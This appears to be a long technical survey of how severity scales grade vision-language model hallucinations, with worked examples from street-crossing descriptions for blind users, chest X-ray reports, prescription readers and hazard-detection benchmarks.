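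A better test would also need results broken down by grade. Both benchmarks count hallucinations, so their scores wouldn't show if training had removed the major ones and left the minor ones. Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4V grade responses before and after training, and the average severity score fell from 0.80 to 0.62. But the responses also became about a fifth shorter, and the comparison didn't include a version trained with ordinary DPO.

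### When more errors improve the score

Both studies reduce a response to one average. Alqahtani and colleagues average over the graded errors, while Xiao and colleagues' published formula averages over all sentences and counts the correct ones as zero.

| Response | Average over errors | Average over sentences |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence with a major error | 3 | 3 |
| The same, plus three correct sentences | 3 | 0.75 |
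| The same, plus three sentences with minor errors | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The same, plus nine correct sentences | 3 | 0.3 |

Averaging severity over errors can make a response score better when it contains more mistakes. A response with one major error, such as a false "walk", scores 3. If it also makes three minor errors, about the awning, the pavement and a parked car, its score falls to 1.5. The response is then rated half as severe, even though the major error is still there.

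Averaging over sentences avoids this when the length is fixed, because turning a correct sentence into a false one always raises the score. Xiao and colleagues chose averaging to stop length from distorting training. But correct sentences dilute the major error. If the model falsely reports a "walk" signal and also describes nine shopfronts correctly, the score drops to 0.3, although the pedestrian is in just as much danger.

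The dilution also affects training. Ordinary DPO gives *r* a weight of 1. A four-sentence response with one major error has an *S* of 0.75, so at the start of training the severity formula pushes the model away from that response less strongly than ordinary DPO would, even though the formula is meant to prioritize serious errors.

Alqahtani and colleagues used *S* only in training, where the small margin limited the problem, and did not report it as a result for their models. The problem would be worse in a published comparison of models, because a developer could lower the average without removing any serious errors. A sum or a maximum would at least never fall when a response gets another error.

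### How often and how confidently a model invents

Another kind of severity scale measures how firmly a model asserts something it can't see. *Tone Matters* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced one for 600 synthetic images that lack the requested information, such as a badge with an illegible name. *LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, expanded the test to 800 images in eight categories, covering unreadable text, unreadable clocks and absent objects.

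Each image has five prompts of increasing pressure. For a badge, the mildest asks whether the name is clearly visible, and the harshest orders the model to provide it "without refusal, explanation, or deviation". Jiang and colleagues gave all 4,000 combinations of image and prompt to nine openly available models. They used a set of rules to determine how often each model claimed to see what wasn't there (the H-Rate). A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, also graded each response from 1 to 5, and the H-Score is the average of these grades.

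| Level | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declines, or states that the target is absent or unreadable | "the name is unreadable" |
| 2 | Reports something else that is visible | reads "POLICE" on the badge without giving a name |
| 3 | Makes a hedged or inferred claim | "maybe it says John" |
| 4 | Makes a confident, specific claim | "the time is 3:42" |
| 5 | Makes a confident claim and adds invented details | "JORDAN written in white capital letters" |

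Levels 3 to 5 count as hallucinations. The judge saw only the prompt and the response, because the correct answer was always that the target was absent or couldn't be read. In the earlier study, one model was asked to try to read an unreadable watch and replied that it seemed to show approximately 3:13, which fits level 3. Under the harshest prompt, it stated the same invented time without warning the user that it might be wrong, which fits level 4.

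Prompts that applied more pressure usually led to more invented answers. Qwen2.5-VL invented an answer in 23% of cases under the mildest prompts and in 42% under the harshest. But in the examples of absent objects, the two harshest prompts changed more than the tone. They also told the model to answer "present" when in doubt, so some of the false answers followed instructions.

The H-Rate and the H-Score can rank models differently. Suppose two models are each shown 100 unreadable labels. The first makes hedged guesses about 40, the second invents elaborate answers for 25, and both decline the rest. The first model has the higher H-Rate, 40% against 25%, but the lower average H-Score, 1.8 against 2.0. Which model is more dangerous depends on how people respond to the hedges, which neither metric measures.

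Jiang and colleagues' table of averages shows little divergence between rate and score, although they concluded that the two diverge substantially in their data. Seven of the nine models have the same rank on both measures, from Qwen3-VL, with a rate of 27% and a score of 2.27, to DeepSeek-VL, with 52% and 3.08. The two best models change places. Gemma-4 has the lowest rate, 2.05% against 14.40% for InternVL2.5, but InternVL2.5 has the lowest score, 1.13 against 1.23.

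Even this exchange is doubtful, because the figures are inconsistent. The text gives InternVL2.5 an average rate of 3.42%, not 14.40%. It also reports rates for Gemma-4 of 13.5%, 1.5% and 0.12% at three of the five levels of pressure, which would make its average over all five at least 3%, not 2.05%. And if 14.40% of InternVL2.5's answers had been inventions at level 3 or above, its average score would be at least 1.29. Either some of these numbers are wrong, or the rules and the judge count different answers as inventions.

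The H-Score also can't isolate how confident the inventions are, because it averages over all responses, including refusals. The score rises when a model invents more often, invents more confidently, or gives harmless level 2 answers instead of declining. The last possibility matters for Gemma-4. With an invention rate of 2.05%, its average would be only 1.08 even if every invention scored 5 and every other answer scored 1, so most of the excess over 1 must come from answers that the rules did not count as inventions. Averaging over the inventions alone, or publishing the share of answers at each level, would fix this.

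A retrospective check by GPT-4o-mini approved 717 of the 800 images, but the reported results use all 800. In the other 83, the supposedly missing name or object may be visible, and a correct answer would then count as an invention.

### Grading the crossing

On the scale of Xiao and colleagues, the wrong awning colour in description B is a minor error, like the green chairs. The false "walk" in description A is harder to grade. The signal is a small part of the picture, and the scene is still a street with a scooter and a shop whatever the signal shows. Moderate seems the most natural grade, though one grader could call it a minor detail and another could argue for major.

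Three other scales use different criteria:

- *Reinforcement learning for captions.* *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) grades mainly by type of error, with 3 for false claims, 2 for missing or incomplete details and 1 for faults of style.
- *Systems of several models.* *Visual Multi-Agent System* (2025) uses a scale from 0 to 100, on which clear but localised hallucinations get 21 to 40 and those that significantly affect part of the answer get 41 to 60.
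- *Emergency images.* *HorusEye* (2026) has its own H-Score, unrelated to that of Jiang and colleagues. It adds up the fabrications, adds half a point for each overconfident expression such as "clearly", and subtracts 0.3 for each suitable hedge.

The rubric of Jiang and colleagues was written for missing information, but its levels can also describe other false claims. Applied to the crossing, the scales give roughly these grades:

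| Scale | What raises the grade | A: false "walk" | B: wrong awning colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | distortion of the overall scene | 2, arguably 1 or 3 | 1 |
| *ClaimDiff-RL* | type of error | 3 | 3 |
| *Visual Multi-Agent System* | share of the answer affected | 21–40 | 21–40 |
| Jiang and colleagues | confidence and invented detail | 4 | 4 |
| *HorusEye* | fabrications and overconfident wording | 1 | 1 |

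Four of the five scales give both errors the same grade. *HorusEye* describes a higher score as a more dangerous hallucination, but its formula has no term for what the statement is about. Only the scale of Xiao and colleagues is likely to put A above B, and only by one step, even though the false "walk" was thousands of times as harmful under the assumed figures in the previous section.

Some harmless errors even rank above the false "walk". If the model invented stripes and white lettering on the green awning, the error would reach level 5 on Jiang and colleagues' rubric, one level above the false "walk". If it reported a parade on an empty street, that would be a major error on Xiao and colleagues' scale. But the errors that distort a scene most are often the easiest to notice, and a pedestrian who heard no band or crowd would probably realise that something was wrong.

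### The case for leaving the user out

These scales don't require the grader to know who took the photograph or why. Most images in research collections come without that information, and guessing could add more disagreement than it removes. A grader can apply the same rubric to a beach, a kitchen and a crossing, and another laboratory can repeat the work. Training needs thousands of graded responses, too many to interview a user about each one.

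Distance from the image can also approximate harm when the description's purpose is unknown. An error about the main subject spoils the description for most people who might use it, while an error about a background detail affects only the few who need that detail. The confidence scales also measure something users care about, since users often can't tell when a label is blurred or a badge they photographed is unreadable.

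But a scale that leaves out the user can still assume what they want. One based on "the viewer's understanding of the scene" assumes they want the gist, while many blind users want one fact, such as a dose or a bus number. Their purpose is often easy to infer from the question or the setting. For example, someone who photographs a pedestrian signal from the kerb probably wants to know whether they can cross.

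Alqahtani and colleagues called their grades "an annotation scale rather than a calibrated real-world risk measure". Still, their version of the rubric takes slightly more account of the user. It reserves "major" for a central error that "substantially changes the answer", so the grade can depend on the question. Wrongly answering "yes" when the pedestrian asks whether the signal shows walk is a major error, and so is wrongly answering "green" when they ask what colour the awning is. The grader can see from the question what the user wants to know, but the two errors will get the same grade until the scale also includes the harm each could cause.

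## Severity scales for medicine labels and medical images

Doctors already sort findings by what has to happen next, so people who test AI-written medical reports can use those categories to grade errors by consequence. For example, the same chest X-ray can show a tension pneumothorax and a cervical rib. In a tension pneumothorax, trapped air compresses a lung and the heart, which can kill a patient within minutes. A cervical rib is an extra rib at the base of the neck and usually needs no treatment. Missing either one would count as one omission if errors were only counted.

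### Five levels of medical hallucination

*Detecting and Evaluating Medical Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2024) introduced the MediHall Score, an early attempt to grade errors by severity. Experienced clinicians helped define five levels of hallucination by their effect on diagnosis and treatment. Each level has a score, and higher scores are better.

| Level | Score | Typical errors |
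|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 0.0 | names the wrong organ, or invents a disease on a normal image |
| Critical | 0.2 | gets the type of disease wrong, or adds another lesion to an abnormal image |
| Attribute | 0.4 | gets the size, shape, location or number wrong |
| Prompt-induced | 0.6 | goes along with a false or implausible premise in the question |
| Minor | 0.8 | gets the type of scan wrong, or how it was taken |
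| Correct statement | 1.0 | none |

Four of the levels roughly reflect an error's consequences, but "prompt-induced" describes where the error came from. If someone asks how large the tumour is when the image shows none, and the model gives a size, that answer could score 0.6. A model that invented the same tumour unprompted would score 0.0, even though the patient is in the same position in both cases.

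An answer to a single question gets the score of its level. For a report, the score is the average over its *n* sentences:

$$H_{\text{report}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} H_j$$

If a ten-sentence report on a healthy person invents a disease in one sentence and gets the other nine right, it scores (9 × 1.0 + 0.0) / 10 = 0.9. A ten-sentence report that makes five minor errors by repeatedly getting the type of scan wrong scores (5 × 1.0 + 5 × 0.8) / 10 = 0.9. The scores are the same even though the invented disease could lead to a biopsy. Adding ten correct sentences to the first report would raise its score to 0.95, the same dilution that affects the sentence average of Xiao and colleagues. The critical level includes omissions, but a finding that the report leaves out has no sentence to grade.

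The severity levels made little difference to which model looked best, even for single answers, where averaging within a report has no effect. Five general-purpose models, from LLaVA-1.5-13B (0.51) to InstructBLIP-13B (0.58), ranked in the same order on the MediHall Score as on plain accuracy, apart from one tie in accuracy.

### Weights by urgency

*CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026) introduces a metric for chest X-ray reports. The metric compares an AI report with a reference report and doesn't average over sentences. A judge model, GPT-5.2, first lists the abnormal findings in both reports, then gives each one a severity weight. It ignores statements that something is normal, so the AI can't improve its score by adding them.

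| Category | Weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1.0 | tension pneumothorax |
| Actionable, not urgent | 0.5 | nodule, moderate fluid around the lung |
| Not actionable | 0.25 | cervical rib, correctly placed tube |
| Expected or benign | 0 | age-related wear in the spine, winding aorta |

The judge also considers the patient's age and the reason for the X-ray, if it has them. Calcium deposits in the aorta, the body's main artery, are expected at age 75 and have a weight of 0. At age 25, they are unusual enough that a doctor may need to act, so they can have a weight of 0.5.

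In the second step, the judge sorts the errors. A false finding appears only in the AI report, and a missing finding only in the reference. If both reports contain the finding but the AI report gets a detail wrong, that is an attribute error. There are eight kinds of attribute error:

- location, including the side of the body
- severity or extent
- shape and appearance
- measurements
- degree of certainty
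- reading too little into a finding
- reading too much into it
- comparison with earlier images

An attribute error counts as 0.5 if it could change the patient's treatment or management, and 0 otherwise. Naming the wrong lung counts, but naming the wrong part of the correct lobe doesn't. A measurement error counts only if it exceeds 2 mm for nodules smaller than 6 mm, or 4 mm for larger ones.

The third step turns the errors into a score. Let *w* be the weight of a finding that both reports contain, and *E* the sum of its attribute errors. The credit *C* for all such findings is

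$$C = \sum_{\text{matched}} w_i \cdot \frac{w_i}{w_i + E_i}$$

With *F* for the total weight of the false findings and *W* for the total weight of the findings in the reference, the raw score is

$$S = \frac{C - F}{W}$$

If *S* is zero or more, it is the final score. If it is negative, the final score is

$$-\frac{F - C}{1 + F - C}$$

which never falls below −1, however much the model invents. When the reference contains nothing with any weight, *W* is zero and the first fraction has no value. A report without weighted false findings then scores 1, and a report with them gets a negative score from the second fraction.

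A model would score zero for giving a completely normal report on a patient who has something wrong. Baharoon and colleagues chose this baseline because they assume that radiologists start from a normal template and add what they find. If an AI report scores below zero, correcting it would probably take more work than starting from the template.

Suppose the reference contains a tension pneumothorax (1.0) and a nodule (0.5). The formula gives these scores:

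| AI report | Score |
|---|---|
| Both findings, correctly described | 1.00 |
| Both, plus a winding aorta that isn't there | 1.00 |
| Both, but the pneumothorax on the wrong side | 0.78 |
| Both, plus an invented finding of weight 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Pneumothorax only | 0.67 |
| Nodule only | 0.33 |
| "Normal" | 0.00 |

Missing the pneumothorax carries twice the penalty of missing the nodule. Context can affect the score even more. If aortic calcification is the only finding in the reference and the AI report omits it, the report scores a perfect 1 for the patient aged 75 but 0 for the patient aged 25, for whom the calcification is weighted 0.5.

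The third row is harder to accept because it penalizes a pneumothorax reported on the wrong side less than a missed nodule, though a doctor who trusted the report could put a chest drain into the healthy side. Baharoon and colleagues defend partial credit by arguing that a radiologist supervises the system, so a correct finding with a wrong detail still draws the radiologist's attention to the problem. This is reasonable if the radiologist looks at the image before anyone acts on the report.

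The ratios between the weights are also open to question, since clinical practice supports the order of the categories but not the specific ratios. An urgent finding counts only four times as much as one that needs no action, so missing four cervical ribs across a set of patients adds as much error weight as missing one tension pneumothorax.

### Testing the weights against radiologists

Baharoon and colleagues first compared CRIMSON's scores with six radiologists' counts of the clinically significant errors in four sets of AI reports on 50 cases. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. CRIMSON reached 0.61 to 0.71 across the four sets. GREEN, an earlier metric that also uses a language model to find errors but doesn't grade them by urgency, did about the same, with 0.62 to 0.70. On Pearson's *r*, which also takes account of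 the size of the differences, CRIMSON did better on all four sets, with 0.71 to 0.84 against GREEN's 0.65 to 0.79.

The researchers also calculated tau from an unweighted count of the errors CRIMSON had found, which isolates the effect of the weights. Tau was 0.72 to 0.74 without the weights and 0.77 to 0.80 with them, a modest improvement with overlapping confidence intervals. The radiologists had counted every significant error as one, whether it was a missed pneumothorax or a missed nodule. The comparison therefore suggests that the weights filter out trivial errors well, but it can't show whether an urgent finding should count twice as much as an actionable one.

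In a second test, RadJudge, a metric has to rank AI reports in the order that three chest radiologists agreed on. CRIMSON passed all 30 cases, and GREEN came next with 10. The same team wrote the test and CRIMSON, and built the cases around the situations CRIMSON was meant to handle, so a high score was to be expected.

The third test, RadPref, is more informative about severity because the radiologists judged reports as a whole instead of counting errors. Three radiologists rated two reports for each of 100 X-rays, from 1 ("completely wrong or clinically dangerous") to 5 (equivalent to the reference). Differences in CRIMSON scores matched differences in these ratings more closely than any other metric's did, and almost as closely as the radiologists agreed with one another. When the judge model and a radiologist found the same error, they gave it the same urgency in 75% to 82% of cases,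 depending on the radiologist. Most of their disagreements were between neighbouring categories.

### A prescription reader that prefers to say nothing

Nobody with medical training checks the output when people photograph their own prescriptions. Jayaraman (2026), in *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?*, tested a phone program that reads a prescription and suggests a reminder for each medicine, which the user can accept or dismiss. He ranked its possible failures, starting with the worst:

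1. It suggests a medicine that isn't on the prescription.
2. It names the right medicine but gets the frequency or duration wrong.
3. It leaves out a medicine.
4. It suggests nothing and doesn't explain why.

Jayaraman calls this order a design choice, not a clinical finding. He reasons that a person who gets no suggestion still has the paper prescription, whereas a plausible but wrong suggestion may become a reminder. That argument works for sighted users, but a blind user can't see that the paper lists three medicines when the program has found only two, so an omission may leave them without a medicine they need.

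The first category also covers errors of very different severity. It includes any name that doesn't match a medicine on the prescription, such as "Aduice", which one of the tested programs suggested after misreading "Advice". Few people would try to take "Aduice", but a wrong frequency for a real medicine is much harder to notice.

Two safeguards follow from the ranking. A set of rules removes any medicine whose name the program can't find in the recognised text, and a confidence gate rejects unclear photographs and asks the user to take another. Jayaraman tested them on 49 photographs of 15 made-up prescriptions, in which the program had 76 chances to find a medicine. The October version used a small language model, while the November version used a larger vision-language model and better text recognition.

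| Version | Right medicine | Medicine not on the prescription | Right medicine, wrong frequency or duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| October, no safeguards | 6 of 76 | 45 | 2 |
| October, rules and gate | 6 of 76 | 1 | 0 |
| November, rules only | 72 of 76 | 0 | 6 |
| November, rules and gate | 51 of 76 | 0 | 3 |

In October the safeguards removed 44 false medicines and no correct ones, mainly because the program had found so few correct ones. In November there were no false medicines left for the gate to stop, but it blocked 21 correctly named ones. Blocking three of these prevented a wrong frequency or duration, but the test recorded no error in the other 18.

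The ranking rates a wrong detail as worse than an omission but doesn't measure whether it is six times as bad, so we can't use it to judge whether the trade was worthwhile. Jayaraman kept the gate to protect against garbled text being turned into a wrong medicine. The loss may be smaller than these numbers suggest, because a user who takes a second, clearer photograph may get the missing medicines identified.

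A safeguard meant to prevent dosing errors introduced seven of the eight found in three test versions. It replaced the model's dosing details with numbers found near the medicine's name. In one case it changed atorvastatin from once to twice a day because it used the instructions for metformin on a neighbouring line. After Jayaraman restricted the rule to the medicine's own line, the November version's dosing errors fell from 12 to 3 with the gate on.

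These results all come from one phone and one person's handwriting, and Jayaraman made many of the changes after seeing how the program failed on these same photographs. The figures show that safeguards can reduce one kind of error while increasing another, but not how often that would happen with real prescriptions.

### Separate scores for separate failures

*RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 200 real handwritten prescriptions from Indian clinics, running each model three times per prescription. It reports separate results for four abilities, which avoids having to decide how many omissions equal a fabrication. Correctness measures how much of the prescription a model gets right, and hallucination measures what it makes up. Engagement measures whether it attempts the filled-in fields and leaves the empty ones blank, and robustness measures how well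 it copes with difficult handwriting.

They also divided the fabrications into three severity tiers. The first covers invented medicines and wrong active ingredients, which "can directly harm a patient". The second covers invented clinical values, such as a diagnosis that isn't on the page. The third covers administrative details.

| Model | Medicines | Clinical values | Administrative details | Total |
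|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 446 | 595 | 325 | 1,366 |
| GPT-5.6 | 600 | 790 | 381 | 1,771 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 530 | 833 | 474 | 1,837 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 549 | 892 | 770 | 2,211 |

GPT-5.6 has the second-lowest total but the most fabrications in the dangerous tier. Claude Opus 5 has by far the highest total, partly because it invented many administrative details, but it made fewer fabrications about medicines than GPT-5.6. A hospital choosing between the two by total count would pick GPT-5.6, which made more of the errors most likely to hurt someone.

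The difference in the top tier is fairly small, though, and most of the errors there are wrong active ingredients rather than misreadings. Prescriptions usually give only a brand name, and the test asked models to supply the active ingredient from their own knowledge. A wrong ingredient could hide an allergy risk or a double dose, but a person who only wants to hear what the label says would never encounter this error.

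The tiers also leave out one of the most important errors. If a prescription is for once a day and the model writes twice a day, the error doesn't count as a fabrication because the field isn't empty. It instead lowers the correctness score, which has no severity tiers. Jayaraman ranks the same error second from the top.

No model led on all four measures. Muse Spark 1.2 invented the least but was also the least likely to attempt difficult fields. GPT-5.6 scored highest on the medicine table, at 58%, while all four models scored between 76% and 79% on the rest of the prescription. Somil and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of scores directly, because a near miss counts as wrong in the medicine table but can earn partial credit elsewhere.

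### Labels at home

Many blind people already use AI to read medicine labels. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, 39 of the 86 respondents (45%) said they would usually or almost always rely on AI alone to do this, although several of the apps warn against it. Fewer would do so for allergen information (37%) or expiry dates (28%). Yet 53% said they leaned towards human help when safety mattered most. More than half rarely, if ever, checked product descriptions with a sighted person.

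Some of them had run into serious errors. One said an app had given "completely different names of medicines" from those on the packet. Another relied on an incorrect description for some time, then grew suspicious because the prescriptions were taking too long to finish, and phoned the pharmacy.

An app misidentified canned pears as canned peaches for a respondent whose husband is very allergic to peaches. This error would only have kept him from eating the pears, but the reverse could have put him in hospital. Both errors confuse the same two fruits and are equally inaccurate, so a severity grade has to record which fruit was mistaken for which. In this case it also has to take the allergy into account.

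The photographs make such errors more likely. In the tests by Garg and colleagues, even the best model's accuracy fell to 69% when a photograph had more than one problem, such as blur combined with bad framing. Rounded labels and dense panels of text also made recognition harder, and medicine bottles often have both. An earlier study that Garg and colleagues cite found that only 46% of 265 photographs blind people took of medicine packages were legible.

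Their accuracy figures treat all recognition errors alike. However, researchers annotated each photograph with the product, brand and variety, and where possible with details that matter for diets and allergies, such as peanut butter in a granola bar. Someone could grade the severity of the models' errors by giving each of these details a weight.

In November 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, advised consumers not to buy camera glasses with built-in AI. It had examined six pairs and tested two in simulated situations, according to Blik op Nieuws' *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af*. The glasses made mistakes when reading medicine leaflets. During a mock resuscitation, one pair said several times that an ambulance was on its way, although nobody had called one. A bystander who believed this might not call for help.

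The authority didn't name the products because its test was a sample and not a ranking, as Biometric Update's *Dutch tests find smart glasses privacy safeguards fail in practice* explains. News accounts don't describe the leaflet errors in enough detail to grade them. Misreading the storage temperature is usually harmless, but missing a warning not to combine two medicines could be fatal.

Metro's *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens test 6 AI-brillen* (2026) reports that the authority's vice-chair, Monique Verdier, said the glasses were unsuitable for anyone, including people with low vision. The authority sees a use for such glasses in reading text aloud. But ID.nl's *AI-camerabril kopen?* reports its argument that the answers have to be right precisely when someone depends on them. CRIMSON takes the opposite approach and is lenient towards wrong details, on the assumption that an expert will check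 them.

### From the X-ray to the crossing

CRIMSON's most useful idea is to assign weights to facts rather than sentences. Before any model describes the crossing, a grader could list what the photograph shows and give the signal a weight of 1.0, the scooter 0.5 and the awning 0. A description's score would then drop by the weight of each fact it omits, and correct statements about shopfronts couldn't offset a serious error. Context can change the weights, as a patient's age does for findings about the aorta, so the awning's colour would get a weight above 0 if the user were being picked up there.

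With these weights, description B, which only gets the awning wrong, scores 1. Description C, "A street with shops", scores 0 because it mentions neither the signal nor the scooter. The score of description A, which falsely says "walk", depends on how the judge classifies the error. If the signal is a correct finding with a wrong detail, A scores 0.78, well above C. If "walk" is a false finding and "stop" a missing one, A scores −0.33. The first classification rewards the model for mentioning a signal whose state it gets wrong, though it seems natural because the signal does exist. A radiologist could check the image and correct such a mistake, but the blind pedestrian can't, so a scale for everyday scenes shouldn't give partial credit when the wrong detail would lead the user to do the wrong thing.

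CRIMSON also gives an invented urgent finding the same weight as a missed one. This is defensible in a hospital, because an invented finding can lead to seriously harmful treatment that the patient didn't need, and a missed one can leave a serious condition untreated. At a crossing, however, wrongly telling a user to walk can get them killed, while wrongly telling them to stop only makes them wait. Weights for everyday scenes therefore have to depend on the direction of the error, as they do for the peaches and pears.

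Medicine labels fall between the two cases. Graders can draw on what pharmacists already know about which medicines are dangerous in double doses and which combinations to avoid. But a person at home usually has no expert to check the description before they take the tablet. Graders can therefore use the medical categories for these errors, but they shouldn't give the partial credit that the medical scales allow.

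Everyday scenes don't have agreed categories either. CRIMSON's limits for nodule measurements follow established clinical practice, and its urgency levels come from a guideline that chest radiologists helped to write, but Baharoon and colleagues expect that other kinds of scan will need new criteria. Graders of street descriptions would have to write the whole guideline themselves, starting with which facts are urgent for a person who can't see the street.

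## Errors about traffic signals, obstacles and directions

A description can get a pedestrian signal wrong by reporting "walk" when the signal shows stop, or "stop" when it shows walk.

### False "walk" and false "stop"

| | Description reports "walk" | Description reports "stop" |
|---|---|---|
| **Signal shows walk** | Correct. The user can cross. | False "stop". The user waits for the next walk phase. |
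| **Signal shows stop** | False "walk". The user may step in front of moving traffic. | Correct. The user waits. |

A false "stop" usually delays the user by a minute or two, while a false "walk" can put them in front of drivers who have the right of way and don't expect anyone to step out.

This difference determines how sure a system should be before it reports "walk". Let *p* be the probability that the signal really shows walk, *L*<sub>walk</sub> the expected loss from a false "walk", and *L*<sub>stop</sub> the expected loss from a false "stop". Reporting "walk" has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *L*<sub>walk</sub>, and reporting "stop" has one of *p* × *L*<sub>stop</sub>. "Walk" is therefore the better report only if

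$$p > \frac{L_{\text{walk}}}{L_{\text{walk}} + L_{\text{stop}}}$$

In the earlier worked example, the expected loss from a false "walk" was equal to 400 five-minute detours. If a false "stop" causes a 90-second wait, or 0.3 detours, the system should be more than 99.9% sure before it reports "walk". If 400 is a hundred times too high, the threshold is still 93%.

*Urban Risk-Aware Navigation via VQA-Based Event Maps for People with Low Vision* (Valls and Sanchez-Riera, 2026) explains that many older assistive systems ran a separate detector for each task, such as finding stairs. This design suits traffic signals well because a detector that only classifies signals can give each image a score, and its designer can require a very high score before the device announces "walk", although this causes more false "stops". A vision-language model that writes a free description has no such setting,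 so a developer would have to ask it about the signal separately and apply a threshold to the probability of its answer.

A false "stop" can be a serious error. Someone already halfway across the road when they hear it may halt in a traffic lane or turn back. A user who keeps hearing "stop" while other people cross may start to ignore the app, even when it is right.

A true statement can also cause the same harm as a false "walk". The model may correctly report a green light for cars, or a "walk" signal for the other crossing at the same corner. If the model takes several seconds to answer, the signal may have changed before the user hears the description. A grader who only checks the words against the photograph would find no error in these cases.

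Some evaluations combine the two kinds of wrong answer. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, showed models street images taken from a car and asked whether it was safe to proceed. Their safety misinterpretation rate gives equal weight to calling an unsafe scene "safe" and calling a safe scene "unsafe". For CLIP, an older model that matches images with phrases, the rate fell from 58% on clean images to 24% on moderately blurred ones. Blur probably didn't improve CLIP's judgement, but it may have made CLIP choose "unsafe" more often. That would lower the rate if most of the scenes were unsafe, though we can't confirm this from the combined figure. An evaluation of pedestrian signal descriptions should at least report how often the model says "walk" when the signal shows stop, separately from the reverse.

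### Missed and invented obstacles

Missing an obstacle is normally worse than inventing one. If a description leaves out a scooter on a kerb ramp, the user may walk into it, whereas an invented scooter usually makes them slow down, feel for it and find nothing. But the user might also step into the road to get around an invented scooter, so the grade has to depend on what the user would do to avoid the obstacle.

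Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Use of VLMs for Navigation Assistance for People with Blindness*, tested models on a simpler task, guiding someone to a vacant chair. Two raters judged separately whether each answer got the destination, the route and the obstacles right. Three answers to the same request show how such ratings can depart from consequences:

- GPT-4o used a table in the room as a landmark but warned of a wet-floor sign that wasn't there. It failed on obstacles.
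- Claude 3.5 Sonnet said that the chair was directly in front of the user, ignoring a table in between. It failed on destination but passed on obstacles, because it had invented nothing.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro wrongly said that the chair was occupied and that no others were available. It gave no directions and suggested sending more photographs.

A grade based on consequences would rate the unmentioned table as more serious than the invented sign, because the table could bruise a person who follows the directions, while the sign immediately leads someone only to walk more carefully. The researchers call the invented sign a "dangerous failure of trustworthiness", and it could indeed damage trust, since a user who finds no sign may doubt the next warning. Gemini's over-cautious answer would be the least likely of the three to hurt anyone, but it would leave the user standing.

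Across 390 answers per model, GPT-4o got the obstacles right in 84%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 82% and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 64%. These percentages combine missed and invented obstacles, so they don't show which model was more likely to miss an obstacle that someone could walk into. Newer models have since replaced all three.

Valls and Sanchez-Riera's study of city streets does separate the two. They collected more than 800 images from 20 cities, and human annotators answered over 18,000 yes/no questions about them. Eight main questions covered stairs, crossings, construction, obstacles, crowding, vehicles, surface conditions and paths outside the pavement. A "yes" led to more detailed questions, such as whether a nearby vehicle was moving. Four models then answered the same questions. Their results imply the following rates:

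| Model | Missed, per 100 hazards present | Invented, per 100 hazards absent |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 66 | 9 |
| LLaVA | 51 | 14 |
| Qwen-VL | 30 | 19 |
| ViLT | 13 | 96 |

InstructBLIP reported the fewest nonexistent hazards but missed two-thirds of the real ones. ViLT, an older model that picks an answer from a fixed list, missed the fewest real hazards because it answered "yes" to almost every question.

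Which model is best depends on how much worse it is to miss a hazard than to invent one. The reported figures imply that the right answer was "yes" for about 36% of the questions. At that rate, in 100 questions Qwen-VL would miss about 11 hazards and invent 12, while ViLT would miss 5 and invent 61. ViLT has the lower weighted error total if a miss counts more than about eight times as much as an invention.

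That would be the wrong choice, because a person who hears a warning at almost every step will stop listening, even to warnings about real hazards. Weights that treat each error separately can't capture how an invented hazard makes the user less likely to act on the next true warning. An evaluation could account for this by setting a limit on false alarms before it compares misses.

### When accuracy hides a missed hazard

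The averages hide large differences between hazards. Valls and Sanchez-Riera broke down Qwen-VL's results by hazard and gave each hazard a weight for their maps of street risk. Recall is the share of real hazards found.

| Hazard | Weight | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 1.0 | 0.17 | 0.92 |
| Damaged, wet or sloping surface | 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| Path outside the pavement | 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
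| Stairs | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Crossings | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Obstacles | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Vehicles | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Crowding | 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

Qwen-VL was best at finding the two types of hazard with the lowest weight. It missed about five in six construction zones and three in four surface hazards, both of which have the highest weight.

The model's accuracy in the table is highest for stairs, but it missed four out of five. This can happen because most street images contain no stairs. Suppose that 30 images in 1,000 do. A model that finds 6 of them has a recall of 0.20. If it also wrongly reports stairs in 29 other images, it is still right about 947 images (6 with stairs and 941 without), so its accuracy is 0.95. A program that always answered "no stairs" would score 0.97.

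F1 exposes the problem because it leaves out the easy "no" answers. In the example, precision (the share of "yes" answers that were right) is 6 out of 35, or 0.17, and F1 is 0.18, the same as Qwen-VL's reported F1 for stairs. But F1 weights precision and recall equally, so it doesn't reflect that missing a staircase is more harmful than a false alarm. Someone choosing a model for blind pedestrians needs to see both recall and false alarms for each hazard.

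The exact recall figures are uncertain. Accuracy must lie between the share of correct answers when a hazard is present and the share when it is absent, but for paths outside the pavement these shares are 0.24 and 0.39, while the reported accuracy is 0.42. The study may have averaged results over groups of images. If it counted recall as zero for groups without the hazard, the true recall for rare hazards such as construction would be higher than 0.17. The table also gives no counts, and a street sequence may show the same building site several times.

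The four models are also old. The newest dates from 2024, and none of the other navigation studies discussed here tested a model released in 2026. A current model would probably find more of the stairs, but a high accuracy figure alone wouldn't show that it did.

### Grading the scene instead of the error

The weights in the table describe how dangerous a hazard is, and Valls and Sanchez-Riera use them to calculate the risk of a street, not the severity of a model's mistake. For each image, the risk is

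$$R = \frac{\max\left(0, \sum_i w_i x_i\right)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

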